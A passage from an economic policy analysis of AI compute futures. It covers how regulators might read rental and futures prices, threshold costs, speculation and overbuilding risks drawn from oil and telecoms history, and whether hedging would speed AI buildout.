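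An alarm that is wrong more often than right can still be useful if the response takes little effort, such as a round of questions to the largest companies, but it would be a poor basis for restricting anyone. The alarm could also come late, since posted rents followed the spread of AI agents in early 2026, and it would not show whether new demand came from more capable models.

### Measuring the effect of a policy

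Officials could watch how compute futures prices move after the government announces an export control, a pause in training or a new rule. Economists have used the same method to study bond yields around model releases.

The direction of a price move after a new export control is hard to interpret. A ban on selling chips to one country leaves more of them for everyone else, and a ban on renting chips to that country's companies removes customers, so either should lower rents elsewhere. A fall after either announcement would suggest that traders expect the control to have some effect. It would not show whether the targeted companies had run short of compute, because they might smuggle chips or rent them through a third country. To judge that, officials would need a reliable rental price from inside the targeted country, where a control that worked should push rents up. CME's contracts include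 no separate price for China.

During a training pause, the forward curve could show how long traders expect the pause to last. If contracts for the next four months fell by 15 per cent and later ones stayed the same, traders would seem to expect demand to return after four months. An unchanged curve would be harder to interpret, because companies might be ignoring the pause, or they might have switched chips they had already reserved from training to serving customers.

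A policy announcement would have to move compute prices by around 10 per cent to stand out, because they would typically move by about 5 per cent in five trading days without any special news. Overseers can seldom average over many announcements, as they can with model releases, because each policy is usually unique. Traders may also expect a rule for months, in which case most of the price change comes before the announcement.

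A rule that covers one chip but not another would be easier to study, because officials could watch the gap between the two chips' prices on the day the rule is announced.

### Pricing a rule

Some AI rules apply once a developer has used a certain amount of computation to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and a California law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Overseers could use rental prices to estimate the cost of reaching these thresholds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 7 million GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost $17.5 million. If the futures price for next year were $2.00, it would cost $14 million.

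With a forward curve, a regulator could estimate how many more companies could afford to cross a threshold by the time a rule took effect. The estimate should use whichever chip is cheapest for the job, often a newer one. It leaves out the cost of failed experiments, data and salaries.

Prices could also help officials estimate what a rule costs the companies that obey it. Suppose an inspection forces a laboratory to leave 50,000 B200 chips idle for ten days. At $4.00 an hour, the 12 million lost GPU-hours are worth $48 million. The laboratory bears this cost even if it owns the chips, because it could have rented them out.

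This figure could be too high or too low. Large customers pay less than the on-demand rate, and at the 27 per cent discount that Compute Desk found in April 2026, the cost would be $35 million. It would be lower still if the laboratory could run other work on the chips during the inspection. But a ten-day delay to an important model could lose the company far more in sales than the chips would earn in rent. A rule that idled chips across the whole industry would also change the rental price, so officials could not estimate its cost by multiplying today's price by the hours lost.

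### Learning who supplies compute

Regulating the futures could produce better data on the rental market. One safeguard the CFTC has raised is an information-sharing arrangement between the exchange and every venue and provider whose data feed the settlement price, though the agency also asked whether such surveillance is technically and legally feasible. The data would interest AI overseers as much as futures regulators, since nobody publishes reliable figures on who has chips to rent.

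Detecting wash trades between related companies would require the most revealing data, because an exchange would need to know who rented the chips as well as who supplied them. The Hyperliquid Policy Center asked the CFTC to set standards for market surveillance (Srinivasan, 2026, *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*).

The data would have large gaps. An arrangement would cover only the providers behind a particular index, and CME's index excludes hyperscalers. Providers might also stop supplying prices to avoid handing over customer records. The CFTC asked whether listing futures would change providers' incentives to publish rates or to disclose how much of their capacity is in use.

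Another model is Form 304, a weekly report that merchants and dealers file on cotton they have agreed to buy or sell at a price not yet fixed. The CFTC publishes the totals. A compute version could cover the capacity providers have promised to customers and the capacity they have left. Officials could combine that with the price to work out whether scarcity or demand had raised rents.

If compute futures were cash-settled, brokers' customer checks would not reveal who was renting chips or training a model. US brokers must verify who their customers are and look for signs of money laundering, and the CFTC asked what extra concerns compute raises on both counts. One plausible concern is that somebody could rent chips with stolen money and use them to mine cryptocurrency. But a futures broker checks the people who trade the contract, and traders of a cash-settled contract never receive any compute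 through it.

That would change if contracts settled by delivery, as Compute Desk hopes. A buyer who held a contract to expiry would receive working machines, and a company barred from renting them directly might try to get them this way. The exchange or the seller would then have reason to check the user. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) notes that the CFTC also asked about disclosure, because compute is geopolitically sensitive.

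### What only direct reporting could show

Futures prices and position reports would not identify who was training a particular model, because a laboratory can train without holding any futures and a hedge fund that uses no chips can hold thousands of contracts. The market data would also leave out compute that companies own and use themselves. The data would not show whether an AI system was safe, since a dangerous model and a harmless one can use the same number of GPU-hours.

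| What officials want to know | Futures prices | Position reports to the CFTC | Reports by cloud providers | Reports by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is training a large model | No | No | Only customers who rent | Yes, if the law covers them |
| How much compute is in use | No | No | Yes, at those providers | For their own models |
| What demand traders expect next year | Yes, plus a risk premium | Hints | Advance bookings | Their own plans |
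| Whether a model is safe | No | No | No | Partly, through test results |
| How quickly the news arrives | At once | Next day | Depends on the rule | Days or weeks |

Developers already have some reporting duties. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ operations. They must also record the computation and energy used in training and give that record to the EU's AI Office on request. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025 with a later start date.

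Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires cloud companies to report what their customers train. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but the Biden administration never finalized it. A 2023 executive order had required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the largest clusters of chips, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

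Companies' direct reports give overseers the information they need most, but the reports arrive after the fact and depend on the companies' honesty. A company loses nothing if its stated plans for next year turn out to be wrong, whereas a trader loses money on a mistaken forecast. The two sources are therefore most useful together. If laboratories' filings implied flat demand while the price of compute futures for the following spring rose steeply, officials would have reason to ask the laboratories about the difference.

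AI governance researchers have focused on how much compute is used and who uses it, while the argument for using prices has come mainly from finance. Bandi's paper and the CFTC come closest to making that argument, but neither explains how an AI regulator would use the information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is a good point for oversight because officials can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because few companies make the chips. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies identify their largest compute customers and alert the government to high-risk cases.

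Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, criticised thresholds of this kind in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her objection applies even more strongly to the price of compute, which is less directly related to a model than the amount of compute used to train it.

### When officials act on the price

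Traders try to forecast the rent that people will actually pay, including the effect of any government action. If officials act on the futures price, traders will allow for that, and officials may no longer be able to learn what they wanted from the price. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott analysed this problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), using examples such as bank supervisors who watch the prices of banks' securities.

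Suppose officials announce that they will restrict the largest training runs if the price of a B200-hour a year ahead rises above $4.00. The restriction would cut rents by $1.50, and traders learn that without it the rent would reach $5.00. Neither $5.00 nor $3.50 can then last as the futures price. If traders bid the price up to $5.00, the restriction follows, the rent is only $3.50 and buyers lose $1.50 an hour. If traders anticipate the restriction and the price is only $3.50, the restriction never comes, the rent reaches $5.00 and sellers lose $1.50 an hour.

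The price will probably be close to $4.00, with traders unsure whether officials will act. If traders see a two-thirds chance of a restriction, the expected rent is $5.00 minus two-thirds of $1.50, or $4.00. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of demand, leaving out any risk premium.

| Rent without a restriction | Futures price | Chance of a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $3.00 | 0 |
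| $4.50 | $4.00 | 1 in 3 |
| $5.00 | $4.00 | 2 in 3 |
| $5.50 | $4.00 | Certain |
| $6.00 | $4.50 | Certain |

Officials set the trigger to learn when demand was becoming exceptional, but the price is the same whether the unrestricted rent would be $4.50 or $5.50.

The trigger also gives a laboratory a reason to sell futures to keep the price below it. In a market that barely met the threshold for survival, the open contracts for an average month would cover about 101,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory that sold that many at $1.00 per GPU-hour below their true value would lose about $100,000, far less than a restriction on its next model might cost it. A sound settlement index would not prevent this manipulation, because it acts directly on the futures price.

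Bond and Goldstein extended the analysis in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (2015), asking how government action changes traders' incentives to use what they know. It can weaken or strengthen those incentives. A government that offsets part of every rise in rents reduces the reward for predicting one, but it may also make trading on a prediction less risky. They concluded that a government may do better to commit in advance to relying on prices less than it would like to once it sees them, and that it should sometimes keep some of its information private.

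One way to reduce the problem is for officials to respond gradually. Suppose rents would be $3.00 in normal conditions, and officials tighten restrictions enough to lower the rent by $1.00 for every dollar the futures price rises above that level. If demand would have raised rents to $5.00 without the restrictions, the futures price would be $4.00, and if it would have raised them to $6.00, the futures price would be $4.50. Because each level of demand produces a different price, officials who know how strongly they respond can work out demand from the price. But traders would earn only half as much from a correct forecast as they would without the response, so they would have less reason to pay for research.

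Officials can also collect their own information. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott found that market prices and an official's own information complement each other. In the trigger example, a price of $4.00 is ambiguous by itself, but officials might be able to tell from cloud companies' booking figures whether demand was moderately high or extreme.

A second market could separate the forecast of demand from the forecast of policy. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott considered a security that pays out if the official intervenes, and Kalshi's event contracts already have the right form. If the futures price were $4.00, a restriction would lower rents by $1.50, and a contract paying $1 on the restriction traded at 67 cents, officials could add two-thirds of $1.50 to the futures price to recover the $5.00 expected without a restriction. They would need to know how much the restriction would lower rents,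 and the event contract's price would also include a risk premium.

The simplest safeguard is to let a price movement start an inquiry but require other evidence before imposing any restriction. Traders would then have less reason to price in the government's response, because a high price alone would lead only to an inquiry. But traders have to believe that overseers will follow this rule. If every inquiry ended in a restriction, traders would soon expect one whenever an inquiry began.

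## Speculation and overbuilding

Lenders and data centre builders could also act on a futures price. If speculators push it too high, lenders and builders might pay for more capacity than AI companies will ever want to rent.

1. Speculators buy futures, and the forward curve rises above the rents that demand for AI would justify.
2. Lenders and builders read the curve as a forecast of revenue.
3. They finance chips and data centres that make a profit only at those prices.
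4. The new capacity opens, rents fall and borrowers default.

A mispriced futures curve for compute would do damage mainly by distorting investment decisions, because speculators have few other ways to disturb the underlying market. An oil trader can fill tanks and leave less oil for everyone else, but GPU-hours can't be stored, and the buyer of a cash-settled contract never receives any.

### Could speculators push the curve up?

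Most of the evidence comes from commodity markets between 2004 and 2008. Oil had never cost more than $40 a barrel before mid-2004. It peaked at about $145 in July 2008 and fell to about $30 by the end of that year. Meanwhile, institutions such as pension funds had started investing in commodities, mostly by following an index of futures prices. Tang and Xiong (2012), in *Index Investment and the Financialization of Commodities*, cite a CFTC estimate that these holdings grew from $15 billion in 2003 to at least $200 billion in mid-2008. That year Michael Masters, a hedge fund manager, told Congress that this money was driving up the price of oil.

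Tang and Xiong found that index investment changed how commodity prices moved. From 1986 to 2004 the correlation between soybean and oil prices stayed between about −0.1 and 0.2, but by 2009 it was close to 0.6. Correlations with oil rose more for commodities in the two main indices than for those outside them. Chinese futures prices showed no such change between 2006 and 2008, so growing demand from emerging economies cannot be the whole explanation. However, higher correlations do not show that prices were too high.

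The Stanford economist Kenneth Singleton came closer to testing Masters' claim. In *Investor Flows and the 2008 Boom/Bust in Oil Prices* (2014), he found that oil futures prices tended to rise after index investors increased their positions. According to Stanford GSB (2011), he thought the resulting price swings were harmful to society but did not blame irrational speculation. James Hamilton and Jing Cynthia Wu later found that this pattern did not hold in newer data.

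Fattouh, Kilian and Mahadeva (2012) reviewed six kinds of study in *The Role of Speculation in Oil Markets* and concluded that the evidence did not support an important role for speculation. One index of speculative trading barely changed between early 2006 and early 2009, while oil rose from $60 to $147 and fell back to $35. Kilian (2014) attributes the price boom to unexpectedly strong growth in the world economy.

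*The Simple Economics of Commodity Price Speculation* (Knittel and Pindyck, 2013) uses data on oil stocks to estimate how speculation affected oil prices. If speculators push the price above the level that balances production and consumption, people use less oil, producers pump more, and the surplus has to go into storage. Knittel and Pindyck calculated what prices would have been without speculation and found that speculation had lowered price peaks by about 5 per cent. Their result depends on supply and demand responding at least somewhat to price.

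On balance, this evidence goes against Masters, although Storm and Breman describe a similar argument over the oil price spike of 2020 to 2022. The evidence is less reassuring about compute. Oil traders can compare a futures price with the cost of buying and storing a barrel, and researchers can check whether oil is being hoarded. Neither check works for GPU-hours, because they can't be stored. A young compute market would also be far smaller. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a fund that put $100 million into CME's contracts would need about 55,000 of them, eleven times the open interest in a market that barely met the threshold for survival.

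Such a fund is plausible. Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* quotes Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, predicting that "a new asset class will be buying futures of compute". But neoclouds would be glad to sell at inflated prices, so the futures curve would rise only far enough to attract them. Prices for distant months could still rise a lot if few neoclouds were ready to trade.

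### Would builders and lenders believe it?

Builders who knew that speculators had caused a price rise would ignore it. *Informational Frictions and Commodity Markets* (Sockin and Xiong, 2015) models what happens when people cannot tell. In the model, companies use a commodity such as copper, and each has only a rough idea of how strong the world economy is. The price combines what they all know. A higher price discourages buying, but it is also a sign that other companies expect strong demand, which encourages buying. If the second effect is larger, companies buy more copper as the price rises.

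In Sockin and Xiong's model, purely financial traders add noise to the futures price, and companies partly mistake it for news about the economy. Speculation can therefore raise consumption without creating surplus stocks. This is an objection to Knittel and Pindyck's method, which assumes that users cut back when speculators raise the price. Officials can make the same mistake as companies. Sockin and Xiong mention that the European Central Bank cited high commodity prices when it raised interest rates in 2008, just before a severe recession.

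The model covers companies that use the commodity, and Sockin and Xiong's 2013 draft leaves the response of suppliers to future research. The compute users in that position would be AI start-ups that see next year's price rise and hurry to reserve chips. Builders face a similar problem, which a short calculation can illustrate. Suppose a builder expects a rent of $2.00 next year, and the futures price then rises to $2.60. If three-quarters of the variation in such gaps has come from real information and the rest from noise, the builder's best estimate is

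$2.00 + 0.75 × ($2.60 − $2.00) = $2.45

If speculators caused the whole rise, the estimate is 45 cents too high. If real news caused it, the estimate is 15 cents too low. Over the years, a careful builder would make both mistakes, building too much at some times and too little at others. Persistent overbuilding requires another cause, such as builders trusting the price too much or failing to allow for steady speculative buying.

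Some evidence suggests that companies misread prices. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Sovich (2019), in *The Economic Impact of Index Investing*, studied companies that use the commodities in the main indices. After index money arrived around 2004, these companies made worse production decisions, and had 6 per cent higher costs and 40 per cent lower profits. Gocek (2020), in *The Economic Impact of Index Investing (Summary)*, adds that managers chose their capacity less well because commodity prices had become less informative. A 6 per cent rise in costs can cut profits that much when margins are thin, for example when costs are 87 per cent of revenue. But the world boom may have affected the indexed commodities most, and its effects are hard to separate completely from those of index money.

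### Reading the curve without selling at it

A builder who believes an inflated futures price can also sell futures at that price. In this invented example, a neocloud buys a chip for $40,000, including its share of the server. It borrows $32,000 at 10 per cent interest and repays about $38,600 in three equal yearly instalments. The chip will run for 24,000 hours over three years and cost $0.60 an hour to operate.

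| | Average rent | Income after running costs | Share of loan payments covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the futures curve implies | $2.50 | $45,600 | 118% |
| What customers end up paying | $2.00 | $33,600 | 87% |

If the neocloud relies on the curve without hedging, it cannot repay the loan from rent. If it also sells futures on all 24,000 hours at $2.50, it gains $12,000 when rents turn out lower, and the lender gets its money back. The chip still gets built, so there is still too much capacity, but speculators bear the loss instead of lenders. A lender can require this hedge, which may also make the loan cheaper.

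The neocloud would need to sell about 33 contracts per chip, or about 33,000 for a modest cluster of 1,000 chips. Selling that many in a thin market would push the price down steeply. The danger is therefore a market with a visible price at which hardly anyone can sell. Lenders who use the futures curve should check whether the borrower has been able to sell at the prices it shows.

### Telecoms, 1996 to 2001

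Industries can overbuild without futures markets. After the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the US market to more competition, phone companies and new entrants borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. Investment in the telecoms boom averaged about 0.8 per cent of US GDP between 1996 and 2003, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). By mid-2002 the industry owed roughly $1 trillion and its shares had lost about $2 trillion in value. WorldCom had about $41 billion of debt when it filed for bankruptcy.

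The research firm TeleGeography estimated in 2002 that less than 3 per cent of the installed fibre was in use. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench is the main expense and companies laid spare strands on purpose. But prices fell so far that many companies could not service their debts.

Builders had been relying on a false forecast. In the late 1990s, WorldCom and others spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department repeated it. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed at the time that traffic was doubling about once a year, which implied eightfold growth over three years rather than about 2,000-fold.

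No working futures market existed to spread or correct this error. Enron's bandwidth trading began only in December 1999, after most of the money had been committed. Prices in an active market for capacity to be delivered two years later might have shown that traders expected steep falls. Or they might have reflected the popular forecast, since investors who could trade telecoms shares believed it until 2000.

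### Letting sceptics bet on a fall

Futures may restrain a boom because selling them is as easy as buying them. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when pessimists have no good way to bet against an asset, optimists set its price. Today, someone who expects GPU rents to halve can bet against a neocloud's shares, but must borrow the shares first and could lose money because of a takeover or a change in interest rates. Selling a compute future is a more direct bet, and lenders could see the resulting price.

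A sceptic can still run out of money before being proved right. Suppose a trader sells 1,000 CME contracts at $2.50, and the price climbs to $4.00 before it collapses to $1.50. The trade ends with a $730,000 profit, but the trader first has to pay the clearing house almost $1.1 million. Many sceptics would give up at that point and buy contracts to close their positions, which would push the price even higher.

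Congress created an unusual test of how futures affect prices when it banned onion futures in 1958. In 1955 two traders, Vincent Kosuga and Sam Siegel, had bought up nearly all the onions in Chicago. They then sold futures and flooded the market with onions. By March 1956 a 50-pound bag that had cost $2.75 the previous August sold for ten cents, less than the price of an empty bag. Growers blamed the futures market, and Congress passed the Onion Futures Act, which is still in force.

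Onion growers harvest most of the crop in autumn, and merchants store it until spring, so a good forecast at harvest helps prevent gluts and shortages later. Holbrook Working found in 1960 that prices had varied less within the season in years when merchants hedged heavily with futures. Roger Gray reported in 1963 that these price swings had grown again after the 1958 ban on onion futures. But Aaron Johnson's study of 1930 to 1968 for the US Department of Agriculture found no clear difference between years with and without futures trading.

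The onion studies provide no evidence that futures make prices less stable, and some evidence that they make prices more stable. They are less useful for understanding investment booms, because a farmer who misjudges the price of onions can plant something else the next year, while a data centre owner who misjudges the price of compute has decades of debt to repay.

### Borrowing for AI in 2026

AI companies and their suppliers are borrowing on a scale that makes overbuilding a serious risk with or without futures. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that US investment in data centres, including chips and power, could average 2.8 per cent of GDP, more than three times the telecoms figure. This assumes that developers build everything they have announced, which is unlikely. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion hyperscalers need for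 extra capacity between 2025 and 2028.

The curve is less likely to mislead lenders who rely on a rich tenant's credit, as many do. Meta sold 80 per cent of its Hyperion data centre project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, about 90 per cent of the project's cost. Meta will rent the site on a series of four-year leases from 2029. If it leaves early and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. Hyperion's lenders therefore care far more about Meta's credit than about next year's H100 rents, and CME's 36-month curve would end around the time the site opened.

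Loans secured on chips are more exposed. Van Nieuwerburgh compares them to loans on aircraft, but aircraft keep their value for much longer. If a neocloud fails, its lender has to sell the machines or rent them out, so the lender needs to estimate rents several years ahead. An inflated futures curve could do most harm here, by making the collateral seem more valuable than it is. Companies that bought bankrupt carriers' fibre could wait years for demand to catch up, but surplus chips would lose much of their value over such a wait.

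In its *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026), the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with strong credit ratings. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion and could come under strain if investors expected less revenue from AI.

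All this borrowing took place before any compute futures traded on a regulated US exchange. Speculators can already finance an AI boom by buying shares and bonds, which fund builders more directly than futures would. Knittel and Pindyck describe how this works for oil. Investors who bid up oil companies' shares make it cheaper for the companies to raise money, and the extra drilling lowers prices several years later. Compute futures could add to overbuilding, most plausibly by encouraging loans to neoclouds, or reduce it if enough sceptics and chip owners were selling. It is uncertain which effect would be larger, but either would probably be small compared with the effect of share prices and cheap credit.

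### Forecasts after a bust

Rents for compute could collapse even while demand for AI grows. Suppose that rents fall by 40 per cent in a year because too many data centres open, while the amount of compute in use doubles. With the demand elasticity of 0.8 used earlier, demand at a constant price has grown by about a third. A forecaster who looked only at the futures curve would wrongly conclude that interest in AI was shrinking. Cheap compute could even speed up research, because laboratories that still had money could run more experiments.

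The curve would also become a worse guide to what traders expected. Lenders who had seized chips would rush to sell futures to protect what was left of their loans, and the speculators who would normally buy them might be short of money themselves. Tang and Xiong cite evidence that after September 2008, financially distressed hedge funds and index traders needed commercial hedgers to take over their positions, whereas they would normally take on risk from the hedgers. If buyers were scarce, compute futures prices could fall well below the rents that traders expected.

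The index might become unreliable at the same time. CF Benchmarks' planned H100 index, for instance, would stay at its last value if neocloud failures left it with too few providers. A bankrupt provider's machines might also go to a single buyer in a private sale that no index recorded.

To account for speculation and overbuilding, a forecaster can track neocloud borrowing and the number of idle chips along with the price of compute. If the futures curve rises while debt grows quickly and more chips stand idle, the rise is more likely due to speculation or easy credit than to demand for AI.

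## Hedging and the pace of AI development

Compute futures could speed up AI development even if futures prices were accurate. A neocloud that sells futures knows roughly what it will earn next year, which makes it a safer borrower. If lenders respond with cheaper or larger loans, the neocloud can install more chips sooner. Whether that is good depends on how fast one wants AI to develop.

### Why hedging might raise investment

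Finance theory long held that a company gains nothing by hedging, because its futures lose about as much as they earn over the years and shareholders can offset risks they dislike by owning other shares. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1992) explained why companies might still want to hedge. A company's own cash is its cheapest source of money, since lenders avoid companies with large debts and investors suspect that a company selling new shares thinks they are overpriced. A company that runs short of cash may therefore drop investments that would have been profitable.

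Froot, Scharfstein and Stein's *A Framework for Risk Management* (1994) illustrates this with an invented drug company. Depending on the exchange rate, the company will have $100 million, $200 million or $300 million in cash, each equally likely, and it can't raise more. Its best research budget is $200 million, which would create $90 million of value. With only $100 million, it would create $60 million. A currency hedge that moves $100 million from the best case to the worst case lets it spend $200 million every time. The hedge breaks even on average, but the average value created by the company's research rises from $80 million to $90 million.

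An oil company gains less from hedging than a drug company does. When the oil price falls, it has less cash, but drilling is also less worthwhile, so in the article's example it should hedge only about half as much. Neoclouds are more like the oil company, because low rental prices for compute leave them short of cash when new chips are a poor investment.

A neocloud still has two reasons to hedge heavily. It has to make its loan payments however low rents go. Hedging may also give it an advantage over its rivals. Froot and colleagues point out that hedging can be worth more when competitors don't hedge, since the hedged company can build while the others can't. If hedging leaves neoclouds with cash to buy chips during a slump, it might make the growth of compute steadier as well as faster.

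Hedging with futures can also drain a company's cash. Suppose a neocloud sells futures on every hour that its 1,000 chips will run over the next two years, or 24,000 of CME's contracts. If prices for all those months rise by $0.50, the neocloud owes the clearing house $8.8 million at once, more than a fifth of what the chips cost at $40,000 each. It collects the higher rents that offset this loss over the following two years. A private forward contract with a dealer avoids the daily payments, but the dealer charges for the risk that the neocloud won't pay what it owes.

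### What weather derivatives did for utilities

Comparing companies that hedge with companies that don't proves little about the effects of hedging, because well-run companies may be more likely to hedge. *Risk Management and Firm Value* (Perez-Gonzalez and Yun, 2013) uses a better test. Electricity and gas companies sell less in mild weather, and until 1997 they had few good ways to insure against it. That year traders introduced weather derivatives, contracts that pay out according to the temperature. Utilities in places with changeable weather had much more to gain from these contracts than utilities in places with steady weather, and the local climate doesn't depend on how well a utility is run.

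*Controlling for the weather* (Chapla, 2012) reports that the study covered 203 companies from 1960 to 2007. Yun contrasted San Diego, where the weather is always mild, with Minnesota, where it varies greatly from year to year. The utilities most exposed to the weather were the most likely to use the new contracts. Those that used them had steadier cash flows, borrowed more and invested more. *In Defense of 'Weapons of Financial Mass Destruction'* (Andrews, 2013) reports that the market value of weather-sensitive companies rose by at least 6 per cent relative to their book value. Yun gave two reasons for the gain. Banks are reluctant to lend to a company when its cash flow is low, so steadier companies miss fewer good projects, and interest on the extra debt reduces their tax.

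This is evidence that hedging can increase investment, but it has limits. Many US states were opening their electricity markets to competition in the same years, and if states with harsh weather opened theirs at a different pace, some of the effect attributed to the contracts may have come from that change instead. California is an awkward example because its power market broke down in 2000. The study also compares companies with each other, so it can't show whether the industry as a whole built more.

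In *Risk management and private debt contracts*, Do, Nguyen and Vu (2024) examined 2,091 bank loans to 144 electricity and gas companies between 1986 and 2017. Hedging with weather derivatives reduced the interest rate by an average of 0.21 percentage points, and by more for riskier borrowers. Borrowers that hedged were also more willing to pledge collateral and accept strict conditions, so lenders may have lowered rates partly in return for this extra protection.

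A neocloud would probably pay more to hedge than a utility pays to hedge against the weather. Do and colleagues note that neither side of a weather contract is likely to be better at forecasting the temperature. But a neocloud knows its own bookings, and a speculator who suspects that it is selling futures because bookings are weak will offer a lower price.

### From a cheaper loan to more compute

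Suppose a neocloud borrows the full $40,000 cost of an installed chip and repays it in four equal yearly payments. The chip runs for 8,000 hours a year and costs $0.60 an hour to operate. The table shows the rent needed to break even at four interest rates.

| Effect of hedging on the loan | Interest rate | Yearly payment | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 12% | $13,170 | $2.25 |
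| Same saving as the utilities | 11.79% | $13,110 | $2.24 |
| Same proportional saving as the utilities | 10.5% | $12,760 | $2.19 |
| Large saving, chosen for illustration | 9% | $12,350 | $2.14 |

The third row adjusts for neoclouds being riskier than utilities. The 21 basis points were about a fifth of the average margin banks charged over their benchmark rate. If the benchmark is 4 per cent, a neocloud paying 12 per cent has a margin of eight points, and cutting that margin by about a fifth would lower its rate by about 1.5 points.

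In the last row, the yearly payment is 6 per cent lower and the break-even rent 4.6 per cent lower. The effect on compute depends on the elasticities of demand and supply, e_d and e_s. If c is the fall in cost, compute in use grows by

c × (e_d × e_s) / (e_d + e_s)

With e_d at 0.8 as before, the growth depends on how easily builders can add capacity.

| Ability to add capacity | e_s | Change in rent | Change in compute in use |
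|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Very large | −4.6% | +3.8% |
| Good | 2 | −3.3% | +2.7% |
| Poor | 0.2 | −0.9% | +0.8% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the largest of these increases, 3.8 per cent, is only about two weeks' growth if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The calculation also applies the saving to every chip, although hyperscalers mostly borrow on their own credit and futures would save them little. If only neoclouds benefited, and they owned a fifth of the chips, the gain would be nearer three days.

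When builders can't add capacity, the saving from cheaper financing goes to whoever owns the scarce input. A neocloud that could afford a $40,000 chip financed at 12 per cent can afford one at about $42,700 at 9 per cent. If chips are scarce, buyers will bid up the price and chip makers will collect the difference. If power is scarce, the owners of sites with grid connections will collect it. Van Nieuwerburgh considers power the binding constraint on large training centres in many places, because grid capacity and permits can take several years to secure.

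The price of the hedge could also wipe out the saving. Futures two or three years ahead would probably sell below the expected rent. At 8,000 hours a year, a discount of ten cents an hour would cost the neocloud $800 a year, almost as much as the $820 it saves on the loan at 9 per cent.

Hedging might matter more by enabling larger loans than by lowering interest rates. A neocloud with $100 million of its own money can buy $500 million of chips if lenders cover 80 per cent of the cost, and $1 billion if they cover 90 per cent. The utilities' extra borrowing suggests that hedging makes lenders willing to lend more, borrowers willing to borrow more, or both. But CME's contracts would run for only three years, so the final year of a four-year loan would be unhedged, when the chip is oldest and its rent is hardest to predict.

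### Token futures and imperfect hedges

Hedging could also raise demand for compute. Xing's token futures are for companies that build products on AI models and pay for those models by the token. If such companies could fix that cost for a year, they might commit to larger projects.

The contract would be based on a "standard inference token", produced by a model that scores at least as well as GPT-4 Turbo did in January 2024 on three tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Each contract would cover one million of these tokens and settle in cash against an average of providers' prices, weighted by volume and adjusted for model quality. No provider could have more than 30 per cent of the weight. The contract would have ten expiry dates, six monthly and four quarterly, and traders would deposit 8 to 12 per cent of its value as margin.

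The contracts look far too small for hedging. At $1.50 per million tokens, a company that spends $1 million a month would need more than 660,000 contracts to hedge one month's spending. The quality standard is also almost three years old, so the index might not follow the price of the models customers now want.

Xing tested the idea on 10,000 simulated price paths for 2026 to 2028. He assumed that prices would trend downwards by about 30 per cent a year, with 40 per cent yearly volatility and about three sudden jumps a year, more often up than down. In the central scenario, a company that hedged 85 per cent of its needs cut the standard deviation of its 12-month costs, a measure of their typical swing, from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens. Xing puts the reduction at 62 to 78 per cent across three scenarios. But he also reports that variance, the square of the standard deviation, fell by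 78 to 91 per cent, which implies that the standard deviation fell by only 53 to 70 per cent.

These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how token futures would perform. The simulation calculates the futures price from the same token price that the company pays, so it leaves out most basis risk, the risk that an index moves differently from a firm's own price. It also leaves out margin calls.

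Basis risk limits how much variance a hedge can remove. In Xing's formula, the best possible hedge removes a share equal to the square of the correlation between changes in the firm's price and changes in the futures price.

| Correlation | Variance removed | Standard deviation removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 69% |
| 0.85 | 72% | 47% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 13% |

Even with a correlation of 0.85, the firm keeps more than half of its usual price swings after hedging. Hedging may work much less well for neoclouds that sell mostly through one-year contracts, because contract prices and on-demand rates moved apart in early 2026. A careful lender would not cut the interest rate much for such a hedge.

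### Who wants faster building

The US government wants these markets partly because they might speed up AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that academics and many start-ups can't afford the long contracts that hyperscalers require for large amounts of compute, and that spot and forward markets solved similar problems for other goods. Selig, the CFTC's chairman, said that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute" (Markets Media, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives*, 2026).

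Selig offered no evidence for this, and American companies took the lead in AI without such a market. The argument about access is more convincing, because neoclouds serve many of the smaller customers that can't sign long contracts, and any extra chips would go partly to them. But cash-settled futures don't provide a university with chips, and a research group that can't afford compute gains little from knowing its price a year ahead.

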